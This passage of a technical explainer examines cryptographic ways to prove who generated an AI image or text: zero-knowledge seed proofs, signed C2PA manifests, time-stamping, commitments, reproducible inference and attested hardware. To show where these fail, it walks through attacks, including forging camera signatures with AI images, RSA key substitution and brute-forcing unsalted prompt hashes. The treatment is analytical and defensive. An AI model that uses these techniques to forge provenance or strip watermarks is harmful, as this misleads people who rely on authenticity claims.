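In the basic protocol, Alice gives her seed to the checker, and anyone who sees it afterwards can use it as she can. Bob can submit the same seed and pass both checks too, which leaves the dispute unresolved. He can also compute her starting noise exactly instead of estimating it by inversion, which makes the watermark easier to remove. He can even blend that noise into a hateful picture so that the picture matches her seed.

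Goren and colleagues let Alice prove in zero knowledge that she knows a seed whose noise matches the picture. They split the input to the hash into a private random part $s$ and a public string $s_{\text{pub}}$, such as "An image of a cat generated by the amazing cat company". The starting noise comes from $h(s \,\|\, s_{\text{pub}})$, so Alice has to choose the string before she generates the picture. Her proof establishes that there is a secret $s$ for which the noise computed from $s$ and this string has a cosine similarity above the threshold $\tau$ with the encoded picture. If Bob copies the proof, he has to keep her string, because replacing it would change the hash completely and the noise would no longer match.

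Such proofs handle whole numbers much better than the decimal arithmetic of ordinary software, so the implementation uses fixed-point integers and looks up the bell-curve values in a table. Memory was a worse problem, because a proof about the whole array of 266,000 noise entries did not fit even on a large server. Goren and colleagues therefore split the array into slices of about 700 entries. For each slice, Alice proves that she correctly computed the noise and its inner product with the picture, and commits to the results. A final proof opens the commitments inside the calculation, adds up the slices and compares the cosine with the threshold.

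On a 256-gigabyte workstation, one slice took 0.765 seconds to prove and 0.415 seconds to verify, and the final step took 0.92 and 0.115 seconds. An array of 266,000 entries needs 380 slices, which would take nearly five minutes to prove and more than two and a half minutes to verify one after another, although Alice can prove them in parallel. The proofs are up to 356 bytes each and come to about 136 kilobytes. At the same rates, the 16,384 entries of a Stable Diffusion 2.0 picture would need 24 slices and take about 19 seconds to prove and 10 to verify. This is practical for an occasional dispute, but it is possible only because the statement leaves out the diffusion model. Proving anything about the model would take far more computation.

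The public string also limits the damage if the private part of the seed leaks. Bob still cannot claim the picture under his own name, because only Alice's string leads to the right noise. But he can remove her mark more precisely, or plant it in other pictures and produce valid proofs that carry her string. The identity-bound seed of Lee, Fang and Chang has no secret to leak. Even without a leak, the proof does not stop Bob from impersonating Alice, because the public string is only text typed by whoever generates the picture. He can choose a fresh secret of his own, write "generated by Alice" into the string and generate the hateful picture himself.

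## Signed records of an output and its author

The simplest public-key proof of authorship doesn't change the model or the picture. Alice writes down what she generated and how, signs the description with her private key, and publishes it with the picture. Only she can produce that signature, whereas anyone can type "generated by Alice" into a NoisePrints string.

### Building and checking a record

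For one picture, Alice's description $R$ could have these fields:

| Field | Content | How a stranger can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the image file | Hash the file again |
| Author | Alice's public key $pk$ | Verify the signature with it |
| Model | Name, version, hash of the weights | Run that model and compare pictures |
| Settings | Prompt, steps, guidance scale, seed | Run the model with them and compare pictures |
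| Time | Date and time from Alice's clock | Impossible from the record alone |

She then computes $\sigma = \mathsf{Sign}(sk, R)$ and attaches $R$ and $\sigma$ to the file.

A signature is computed from the exact bytes of a record, so Alice and the checker must write $R$ in exactly the same way. If one program puts a space after a colon and the other does not, the signature will not verify. Record formats therefore specify the order of the fields, the spacing and how numbers are written.

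*The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) proposes a receipt of this kind for AI output. The paper is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body, and this version expired in early November 2026. The issuer, such as the company that runs the model, signs the hashes of the input and the output, the model's name and version, a hash of its weights if available, the generation parameters and the time. The format bans decimal numbers from the signed part, so a temperature of 0.7 becomes the text string "0.7". Each receipt also contains a sequence number and the hash of the issuer's previous receipt. If an issuer signs two receipts with the same number but different predecessors, anyone who has both can prove that the issuer cheated or lost control of its key.

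En Nakhai's draft is still rough. It lists the name of the signature algorithm among the signed data, but its formula for the signed bytes leaves out the entire block containing that name.

When a picture editor receives Alice's file, the editor hashes it and compares the hash with the output field. The editor then runs $\mathsf{Verify}(pk, R, \sigma)$ and finds out by other means whether $pk$ is Alice's key. The editor doesn't need a secret or a copy of the model for any of these steps.

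The hash makes the check strict, because changing one bit of the input flips, on average, half of the 256 bits that the hash function SHA-256 outputs. The letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in the usual computer encoding, but their hashes begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. If Bob changes one bit of the picture, its hash no longer matches the record. If he changes "33 steps" to "34 steps" in the record, the picture's hash still matches but the signature fails. To repair either, he needs a signature on a new record, and he can only make that signature with a different key. Recompressed copies also fail, which is why some watermarks carry signatures designed to survive edits.

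### C2PA manifests

C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials, is the main signed record in use. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a UK government trial of it on some official content in October 2026. The details below come from version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

A C2PA record is called a *manifest*. It contains *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as which camera took it or which edits someone made. A *claim* lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the signer signs the claim, so one signature covers any number of assertions. The signature stays valid if a later editor deletes an assertion, such as a GPS position that could endanger someone, because the signed claim contains only the assertion's hash. The editor has to declare the deletion, and may not delete the list of actions or the hash of the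 file.

That file hash is the *hard binding*. In a JPEG, the manifest sits inside the file whose hash it contains, so the hash has to skip the manifest's bytes. A validator, the software that checks manifests, must then confirm that the skipped bytes contain only the manifest and padding, since Bob could otherwise hide changes there. For plain text, version 2.3 encodes the manifest in invisible Unicode characters within the text, so a retyped copy lacks the manifest.

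A *soft binding* is either a fingerprint computed from the visible content or an invisible watermark. It still works after the file is resized or recompressed, and a checker can use it to look up a lost manifest in a public repository. Since different files can share a fingerprint, the specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding.

Validators report different errors for different changes. An altered picture produces a file-hash mismatch, an altered assertion produces a mismatch with the hash in the claim, and an altered claim produces a signature mismatch. A file-hash mismatch does not show whether someone changed the picture or attached the wrong manifest.

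The list of actions can show that a file is AI output. The entry for the file's creation can include a source type, and one of the standard values means media created by a trained algorithm. The standard also has type labels for a generator's prompt and seed, so a service can attach both as inputs.

The signer vouches for assertions listed as "created" but not for those listed as "gathered", which come from elsewhere. C2PA gives information entered by a human as an example of a gathered assertion. If a customer types a name into an image service, the service can list it as gathered in a signed manifest. A reader who sees a valid signature next to the name could easily think the service vouches for it.

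### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these bytes and statements, but not that the statements are true. Under its guiding principles, C2PA only confirms that assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering".

Suppose Bob deletes Alice's manifest and signs the picture himself. An accurate editing program would record that it had opened an existing file and would keep her manifest as an "ingredient" of the new one, but Bob can use a program that records the file as newly created. The specification requires one entry or the other, but a validator cannot determine which is true. If Alice left a copy of her manifest in a repository, a checker may find it through the soft binding. The picture then has two valid records, and the checker needs other evidence, such as dates, to choose between them.

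Alice can lie in her own records too. She can name a more prestigious model, or sign the hash of a photograph and call it AI output. If the model is public and the stated settings include all the randomness, anyone can rerun the model with those settings and see that it produces a different picture. With a hosted model, outsiders usually cannot repeat the run. A company could answer requests with a cheaper model than the one named in its receipts, and the signatures would still verify.

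One advantage of company receipts is that the company usually has no stake in a dispute between Alice and Bob. But a receipt is only useful in that dispute if it identifies the customer. En Nakhai explicitly leaves this out of the Crovia Seal, which "binds bytes, not personhoods". If Bob copies such a receipt along with the picture, he can present it as convincingly as Alice can. She could show that she knows the prompt behind the input hash, but Bob may have guessed it. A better receipt would include a public key supplied by the customer. A judge could then ask both of them to sign a fresh random message, and only Alice could produce a signature that matches the key.

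Alice's signature no longer proves authorship if Bob steals her private key. The certificate authority that certified her key can revoke the certificate. Under C2PA's rules, a signature remains valid if a trusted time stamp shows that it existed before the revocation. Without a time stamp, even the signatures Alice made before the theft become invalid. Bob cannot backdate his forgeries unless he also controls a time-stamping authority, but anything he signs between the theft and the revocation looks genuine. Revocation also lets Alice disown a picture she regrets signing by claiming that somebody stole her key.

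### A camera that signed an AI picture

Bob doesn't need the key if he can get the device that holds it to sign his file. In August 2025 Nikon announced firmware for its Z6III camera that let photographers load a certificate so the camera could sign their pictures under C2PA. Within days Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA to the memory card of a Z6III and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. He did not have to break any cryptography, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains.

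Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, wrote it into Nikon's raw format and had the camera sign the file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a customer email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. PetaPixel notes that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. Other checking sites still accepted the false pictures after that, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation only works if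 the validator checks for it, and C2PA makes the online check optional because the query can reveal which file someone is validating.

A camera that works perfectly can still sign a photo of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional. Apple's recent design signs the pixel data at the sensor, but developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that it could also sign a photo of a screen.

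An AI service has a similar weakness. Bob could upload Alice's picture to a service that edits images, ask for a change too small to see, and receive a signed record for the result. Unless the service lists the upload as an ingredient, the record will make it look as if he generated the picture from nothing.

### A rival key for the same signature

In all of these attacks, Bob obtained a new signature. With some signature schemes, he can instead keep Alice's signature and find a different public key under which it is valid. Cryptographers call this a key-substitution attack.

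The RSA signature scheme shows how it works. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, $N$ and $e$. In its basic form, $\sigma$ is a valid signature on a message with hash $h$ if dividing $\sigma^e$ by $N$ leaves the remainder $h$. Suppose Alice's key is $(33, 3)$, the hash is 4 and her signature is 16. The signature is valid because

$$16^3 = 4096 = 124 \times 33 + 4.$$

Bob picks his own modulus, $77 = 7 \times 11$, and searches for an exponent that turns 16 into 4. The exponent 23 works:

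$$16^{23} \bmod 77 = 4.$$

Alice's signature is now also valid under Bob's key $(77, 23)$. Because Bob knows the factors of 77, he can compute the matching private exponent, 47, and sign any other message, so he would pass a judge's test of signing a fresh one. With keys of realistic size, he chooses primes $p$ for which $p - 1$ has only small prime factors, which makes it easy to find an exponent that fits Alice's signature.

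The security game for signatures covers only forgeries under Alice's key, so it does not rule this out. Bob creates a new key after Alice has signed, and her existing signature verifies under it.

Pornin and Stern (2005), in *Digital Signatures Do Not Guarantee Exclusive Ownership*, named the missing property and showed that both RSA and the US government's Digital Signature Standard lacked it. A scheme has *exclusive ownership* if, for every signature $\sigma$ that Alice has made, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of finding another key $pk'$ and a message $m'$ that go with it:

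$$\Pr[\mathsf{Verify}(pk', m', \sigma) = \mathsf{true}\ \wedge\ pk' \neq pk] \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The message $m'$ may be the one Alice signed or a different one. Bob uses the same message if he is claiming her record, but an attack with a different message nearly broke much of the web's security. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites. In an early design of its protocol, a site's owner proved control of a domain by signing some data and placing the signature in a file on the site. In the attack, as the cryptographer David Wong describes it, Alice has already done this for her domain when Eve opens an account and asks to recover the same domain. Let's Encrypt gives Eve new data to sign. Alice's old signature is still on the site, so Eve constructs a key pair that makes it a valid signature on the new data, and registers the public key. Let's Encrypt fetches the file,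 verifies the signature, and grants Eve the domain.

The standard fix is for the signer to include the public key in the signed record, and for the checker to compare it with the key used for verification. A record that names Alice's key fails this comparison under any other key. If Bob writes his own key into the record, the hash changes with every key he tries, but the attack on RSA required him to know the hash before choosing the key. Another version attaches a hash of the key and the message to the signature. The same extended signature could then verify under two different keys only if someone had found a collision in the hash function.

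Some signature schemes are less vulnerable to false authorship claims made with a substitute public key. Ed25519, which the Crovia Seal uses, hashes the public key together with the message. With ECDSA, which C2PA allows, anyone can compute a second public key that verifies a given signature. They would not know the matching private key, though, so asking them to sign a new message would reveal the false claim.

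Bob can claim a picture by simply signing his own record, but key substitution becomes useful when Alice's signature has an early date, which then appears to support his key. C2PA time-stamps the signature itself, so it matters whether the certificate is part of the signed data. New manifests must include it there. Older versions of the standard also allowed it outside, and validators still accept that layout. In principle, Bob could take an old RSA-signed manifest with the certificate outside the signed data and substitute his own certificate while keeping Alice's signature and date, provided that he could get an authority to certify his unusual key.

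### Proving when a record existed

Alice's own clock can't serve as evidence of the time, because she can set it to any date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, published by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta in 1991, described how an outside service could date a document without reading it. Alice sends only the document's hash. The service adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the signed record.

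This still leaves the service free to backdate. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link each certificate to the one before it. In simplified form, if $h_n$ is the $n$-th hash to arrive and $t_n$ its time, the service computes

$$L_n = H(n, t_n, h_n, L_{n-1})$$

and signs it. To insert a document into last month's sequence, the service would have to change every later link, and its other customers already hold those.

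In later work with Dave Bayer, they made this more efficient with a hash tree. The service hashes documents in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, which it publishes somewhere hard to alter, such as a newspaper. To prove that her document was in a batch of a million, Alice needs only the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path to the top, 640 bytes in all. The optional log entries in the Crovia Seal work the same way.

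C2PA uses the simpler arrangement, in which dates are not linked to one another. Its signers send a hash to a time-stamping authority and receive a signed date, under an internet standard called RFC 3161. Validators keep a separate list of time-stamping authorities they trust. C2PA does not require them to check whether an authority's certificate has been revoked, so someone who stole an authority's key might be able to backdate records for a long time.

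A reliable time stamp proves only that the data existed by a certain moment. To show that a record is not older than she says, Alice can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's headlines. Neither date shows who made the picture, since Bob can stamp a copy too. But if Alice stamps her signed record before anyone else has seen the picture, Bob cannot get an earlier date for his copy. Proving that Alice generated the picture, and didn't just have it first, then depends on ordinary evidence about who had access to her files.

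### The person behind the key

A signature can be traced to a key, and a certificate links that key to a name. C2PA's own trust list covers authorities that certify hardware and software, so the signer of a manifest is typically a product or its maker. A manifest is "valid" if it meets all the technical requirements, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to a listed authority. A user can also keep a private address book of keys, so an editor who has worked with Alice for years could trust her key without any authority.

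Personal identity is handled by an extension, which C2PA (2024) attributes to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The named person signs their own assertion containing the file's hash, so no one else can move that person's name to another file. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines how such assertions can connect to commercial and government identity systems. That connection makes a claim of authorship more convincing but worries privacy advocates.

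The human rights organisation WITNESS has made the most detailed objection. Its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* identifies journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers as most at risk, and uses seven scenarios to explore how the technology could disclose identities and help build profiles of behaviour. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report's warning that the system "links identity to specific digital content with cryptographic precision". Checking a file can also expose viewers by leaving a record of who looked at it. WITNESS's earlier slides, *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, give the example of an activist who accidentally includes a location in a manifest and becomes a target.

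One reply is that nobody has to take part. C2PA (2025) presents Content Credentials as opt-in, and later signers can remove sensitive assertions. This reply is weaker when people aren't free to refuse. The same WITNESS slides describe a scenario in which a government uses the system to impose identity requirements on journalists. A platform that ranks unsigned content lower would also put pressure on people to sign. WITNESS asks for safeguards on how provenance tools are used, not for the tools to be abandoned.

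A signature does not need to include a legal name. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes options that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documents abuses by a hostile government and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer, because a court could then force it to do so. Group signatures could help in such cases because they prove that some member of a group signed without revealing which one, although in many designs a manager can still identify the signer. Anonymity can also depend on trusting a company. Apple promises anonymity in its design, but critics cited by InfoQ note that this promise depends on Apple's cloud.

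A pseudonym works well for proving authorship. Alice can sign under a key that nobody connects with her and, years later, prove that it is hers by signing a fresh message with it. Until then, anyone can see that all the pictures signed with that key have the same author, and one careless detail could identify her as the author of every one. Using a new key for each picture avoids this, but she then has to store all the keys and gains no reputation under any of them. If she signs with full anonymity, she may be unable to claim the picture later unless the scheme has a property called *claimability*, which lets the true signer identify herself.

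A verified name does not make Alice an author in law. The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output, but that human selection, arrangement and editing can earn protection. The same year, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. British legislation of 1988, by contrast, treated the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work, which is close to the sense in which Alice is an author here. The Beijing court protected Li's picture but rejected Zhou's claim for lack of original records. A signed history of prompts, drafts and edits can therefore help Alice, especially if she time-stamped it as she worked and so could not have invented it for the lawsuit. It can also count against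 her if it contains only one short prompt and no edits.

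## Commitments to the prompt and settings

Once Alice attaches a signed record to her picture, everyone can read her prompt. She may want to reuse the prompt without sharing it. A commitment lets her fix the prompt, seed and settings when she makes the picture and keep them secret until somebody disputes her claim.

### Hiding and binding

In Alice's commitment $c = H(r \,\|\, x)$, $r$ is a random string called a salt, and $x$ contains her generation parameters. She opens the commitment by revealing $r$ and $x$.

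The commitment is *binding* if she cannot open it in two ways. For every efficient attacker $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\Pr[(r,x,r',x') \leftarrow \mathcal{A} : H(r \,\|\, x) = H(r' \,\|\, x'),\ x \neq x'] = \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Collision resistance prevents Alice from opening the same hash to two different prompts, provided that every salt has the same length. Otherwise, she could move the last character of the salt to the front of the prompt without changing the hash.

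The commitment is *hiding* if Bob can do only negligibly better than chance at guessing which of two prompts it contains. He names the two prompts, and a referee commits to one of them at random with a fresh salt. Collision resistance alone does not guarantee this. A function that outputs $H(z)$ followed by the last bit of $z$ would still resist collisions, but it would leak a bit of the prompt. Cryptographers therefore usually assume that $H$ behaves like a random function.

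An unsalted hash of a short prompt does not hide the prompt. En Nakhai puts confidentiality out of scope for the Crovia Seal, whose receipts contain a plain SHA-256 hash of the input and the input's length in bytes. If the prompt is "red fox", Bob can see that it is 7 bytes long. There are $27^7$, or about 10.5 billion, strings of seven lower-case letters and spaces. A good consumer graphics card can hash about ten billion strings a second, so Bob can find the prompt in roughly one second by trying them all. For longer prompts, he can guess whole words. Four words from a list of 2,000 common ones give $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ combinations, which take 27 minutes to hash, and he can start with words that describe the picture.

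With a salt of 128 random bits, Bob has to guess the salt as well. Even if he suspects "red fox", he needs up to $2^{128}$ hashes to confirm it, which would take about $10^{21}$ years on the same card. The Crovia receipts contain a random value, but it is public and isn't part of the hashed input, so it doesn't slow him down.

Alice has to keep the salt as carefully as the prompt, because she can't open the commitment without it. If she computes all her salts from one secret key with a pseudorandom function, she can back up that key instead of every salt.

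Neither property stops Bob from copying $c$. He can publish it under his own name, wait until Alice reveals $r$ and $x$, and then open the copy with the same values. Alice can prevent this by including her public key in $x$, so that the copy opens to a record that names her.

### Revealing the model but not the prompt

Suppose a magazine accepts AI pictures only from certain models and asks Alice which one she used. With a single hash she would have to reveal everything or nothing. A hash tree like the ones in time-stamping lets her reveal one field. She divides her record into four fields:

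1. her public key and the hash of the picture
2. the model's name, version and weights hash
3. the prompt
4. the settings and the seed

Each field $x_i$ gets its own salt $r_i$ and becomes a leaf of the tree, and she hashes the leaves in pairs:

$$\ell_i = H(0, i, r_i, x_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(1, \ell_1, \ell_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1, \ell_3, \ell_4), \qquad c = H(1, h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

She publishes only $c$. She reveals $x_2$, $r_2$, $\ell_1$ and $h_{34}$ to the magazine, which computes $\ell_2$ from $x_2$ and $r_2$, then $h_{12}$, then $c$, and compares the result with the published value. The magazine learns the model version, and everything else stays hidden.

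The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish leaves from inner nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as the content of a field. The number $i$ in the leaf formula prevents Alice from presenting one field as another. The separate salts prevent the magazine from testing guesses of the prompt and settings against $h_{34}$. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what a language-model service ran, uses leaves that also contain a position, a salt and the complete value.

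### Fixed parameters may not be the ones that made the picture

A commitment proves that someone fixed certain parameters, but not that those parameters produced the output. For example, Alice could commit to the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk", the seed 7 and the hash of a holiday photograph that no model made. The binding property would only stop her from changing those values later.

A checker can close this gap by running the model again, verifying a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, or relying on hardware that signed a statement about the run.

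### Running the model again

Rerunning the model takes about as much computation as the original generation, and the checker has to trust only their own computer and software. But the checker needs the model's weights and learns the prompt and seed. Alice can let only one court expert run the check, but then everybody else has to trust the expert.

The technical difficulty is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits computes $(1000 + 4) + 4$ as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down twice, but computes $1000 + (4 + 4)$ as 1010. Graphics cards keep more digits, but they split long sums among many parallel units, and the order varies. According to *DiFR* (2025), the order often depends on how many requests a server is processing together, and the type of card and the software version also affect the result.

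A tiny difference in a computed probability can change a word of generated text and everything after it. Suppose the sampler's random number after "the sea was" is 0.4999998. A machine that gives "grey" a probability of 0.5 writes "grey", and a machine that gives it 0.4999996 writes "calm". Small differences usually stay small in an image, because an image model doesn't choose between words, but the new file still has a different hash.

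The numbers agree exactly if the software always adds in the same order and the model, implementation and device stay the same. *DiFR* notes that the checker can then demand an exact match. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single chip architecture for this, because even NVIDIA's A100 and H100 cards round slightly differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used systematic tests to work out how three generations of NVIDIA cards round and in what order they add, so an ordinary processor can now reproduce those cards' matrix multiplications exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead changes the software on the cards so that three generations compute a model's linear layers with identical bits. Both methods cover matrix arithmetic, which is most but not all of the computation needed to generate an output.

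Where exact agreement isn't possible, the checker needs a tolerance. *TAO* (2025) derives one for each operation from the floating-point arithmetic standard and accepts an output within it. Song also sets a tolerance per operation, but checks only a random sample of steps. Each sampled step starts from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from step to step. In tests on five models, these tolerances rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks.

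Tolerances and sampling also let some false records through. At Song's default thresholds, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This is acceptable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, since the switch would affect nearly every step, but it can't prove that Alice's model wrote a particular text, because she could have rewritten nearly half of it by hand. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

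### Proving the whole generation

With a zero-knowledge proof, Alice could keep her parameters secret even during the dispute. The public values would be her commitment $c$, the output $y$ and a commitment to the model's weights $W$. She would prove that she knows $r$ and $x$ for which

$$c = H(r \,\|\, x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = F(W, x),$$

where $F$ is the complete generation. Unlike the proof about a NoisePrints seed, this one has to cover the whole model.

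A proof of this kind needs an $F$ with exactly one output for every input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces a language model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers and lookup tables. Its sampler gives each candidate token a whole-number weight, with 4,096 for the most likely, and adds the weights to get a total $Z$. A hash of the seed and the token's position supplies a 30-bit number $u$. The sampler computes $w = \lfloor uZ/2^{30} \rfloor$ and picks the token at which the running total of the weights first exceeds $w$. After "the sea was", the weights would be about 4,096 for "grey", 2,458 for "calm" and 1,638 for "loud", which add up to 8,192. If $u$ is 60% of $2^{30}$, then $w = 4{,}915$, and every machine picks "calm".

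Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. Anthropic's FlashProve and Sable appeared in November 2026. The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
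|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s per run | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s |

Sable and FlashProve each need a single data-centre or workstation graphics card. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and FlashProve needs about 72 times the computing power of ordinary use. It also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which is done once.

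These prices are low enough for an author with one valuable text to defend, but the systems don't quite prove what Alice needs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the purpose as letting a provider prove which model produced a response. The customer then knows the prompt and the provider may want to hide the weights, whereas Alice used a public model and wants to hide the prompt. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and its checker has to see the prompt. FlashProve is zero-knowledge and hides the weights, but Solberg points out that by default it checks only one token, the most likely continuation, and doesn't check sampling. Since the seed only affects sampling, a FlashProve proof cannot link a text to Alice's seed. A Sable proof covers the seed, every token and where the text ends. In principle, a system could combine Sable's coverage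 with a hidden prompt, and Song's design already hides the system prompt that a provider adds to a customer's request.

Alice would also have to plan ahead. The provable, whole-number version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, so it would almost certainly produce a different text from one she generated last year with ordinary software. Song avoids this by keeping the ordinary arithmetic and proving only the sampled steps, but the prototype needed 450 seconds of graphics-card time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

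Proofs for image models are further behind. *opp/ai* (2024) estimated that proving Stable Diffusion's denoising network would take about 17,775 terabytes of memory and more than four years. Later image schemes prove less of the computation. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) proves selected layers and ties the proof to a fingerprint of the picture. *PP-Mark* (2026) checks samples from a committed record of the run and does not repeat the diffusion inside the proof. The four-year estimate is probably obsolete, though. Fifty steps with two predictions each require a hundred passes through a network of less than a billion parameters. By a rough count, this takes fewer multiplications than the 4,096 tokens that Sable proves in a minute and a half. Someone would still have to build an exact whole-number version of the image model that makes equally good pictures.

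The checker doesn't have to trust Alice, a company or a chip maker. For Sable, Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes at $2^{-103}$ per attempt. The checker does need software without mistakes and the right commitment to the weights, which anyone can recompute if the model is public. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team does not promise that its paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match.

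### Attestation from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the operating system and other programs. When software starts inside it, the hardware signs a measurement of that software with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends from the processor to the graphics cards and the links between them, so that prompts, outputs and weights stay encrypted wherever the machine's operator could read them.

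*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses such hardware to certify that a committed model produced a given output from committed inputs. The software hashes the weights once at startup, hashes each result into a leaf of a tree, and has the hardware sign only the root. Alice could send her prompt and salt to such an environment over an encrypted connection. The software would compute $c$, generate the picture, and return it with a signed statement containing the weights hash, $c$, and the picture's hash. A checker could verify the signature without learning the prompt or repeating the run, so rounding wouldn't matter.

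This keeps the prompt private with by far the least computing overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation of the processor and graphics card took about 1.18 seconds.

In return, the checker has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, manufacturers have kept overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a particular problem for authorship because, if Alice runs the hardware at home, the person whose honesty is in question has physical access to it. An attestation from a large data centre is more convincing if the operator isn't helping her. The hardware generation also matters.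 According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between cards, but its successor does.

The checker must also know what the measured software does. If the software accepts a starting image, Bob can upload Alice's picture and get it attested, just as he could get it signed by an image-editing service.

### An author who commits to many variants

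Binding applies to each commitment separately, so it doesn't stop Alice from committing to a thousand prompts for popular subjects, such as "red fox in snow" and "lighthouse at dusk". If Bob later publishes a picture of a fox, she can open just the matching commitment, which is older than his picture, and keep the rest hidden. Her false claim will look strong if the court only compares the prompt with the picture by eye.

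Committing to a thousand guesses hardly helps Alice if the court requires the committed parameters to reproduce Bob's picture, because she would have had to guess the starting noise as well as the subject. She could still cheat when many parameters produce the same output. If the disputed text is the single word "Paris", she can commit to fifty questions with that answer and later reveal whichever makes her look most original. A rerun, a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation would confirm any of the fifty.

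If receipts are numbered and linked, like those of the Crovia Seal, a checker can at least find out how many commitments there are. A court that receives number 731 of 1,000 can then ask for the other 999. This only works if Alice cannot switch between keys. The court should also insist on a fixed tree with four leaves, because otherwise a single published root could cover a thousand complete records.

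Sable limits the choice of seed by computing it from hashes of the model and prompt and a random number that the customer supplies. A dishonest server could still refuse to answer until it gets a number that leads to an output it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count the refusals, or send their numbers only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. Such a rule would be too strict for an author, who can honestly make many pictures and keep the best one, as Alice did with her forty.

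### A rival who commits after publication

Bob can download Alice's published picture, guess a prompt and commit to both under his own key. His commitment is as binding and hiding as hers. If Alice time-stamped her commitment before publishing the picture, it predates Bob's, which supports her claim. If she never made a commitment, his may be the only record in the case.

If Bob only has a guess, he will fail when the court asks him to regenerate the picture. But the court must require a seed rather than the starting noise, because he could approximate the noise by inversion. Alice's seed must also be too long for him to find by searching.

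If Bob has the full recipe, however, for example because Alice opened an earlier commitment in public, he can pass a rerun, produce a valid zero-knowledge proof or repeat the generation on attested hardware. Song states that such zero-knowledge proofs show only possession of a valid computation, regardless of which machine carried it out. Alice can keep the recipe from Bob by proving her claim in zero knowledge and never opening the commitment. If he gets it anyway, only the dates distinguish their claims.

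## Deriving the seed from the author's identity

Bob can misuse a complete recipe for Alice's picture because an ordinary recipe doesn't depend on who runs it. Lee and colleagues change this by computing the seed from the author's identifier. Bob can still get Alice's picture by running her recipe with her identifier, but then the recipe names her. Substituting his own identifier produces a different picture. The scheme needs no secret and no change to the model. Lee and colleagues first posted it in March 2026 and presented it in November at CCS, a computer security conference.

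### Registration and generation

Before generating anything, Alice must register an identifier $i$ that no other author can use. She can do this on a public ledger, or on her own website if an archive such as the Wayback Machine keeps a dated copy.

For each picture she draws some random bits $r$ and computes the seed from the settings $m$, the prompt embedding $e$ and these bits:

$$u = f_i(m, e, r), \qquad I = L_m(e, G(u)).$$

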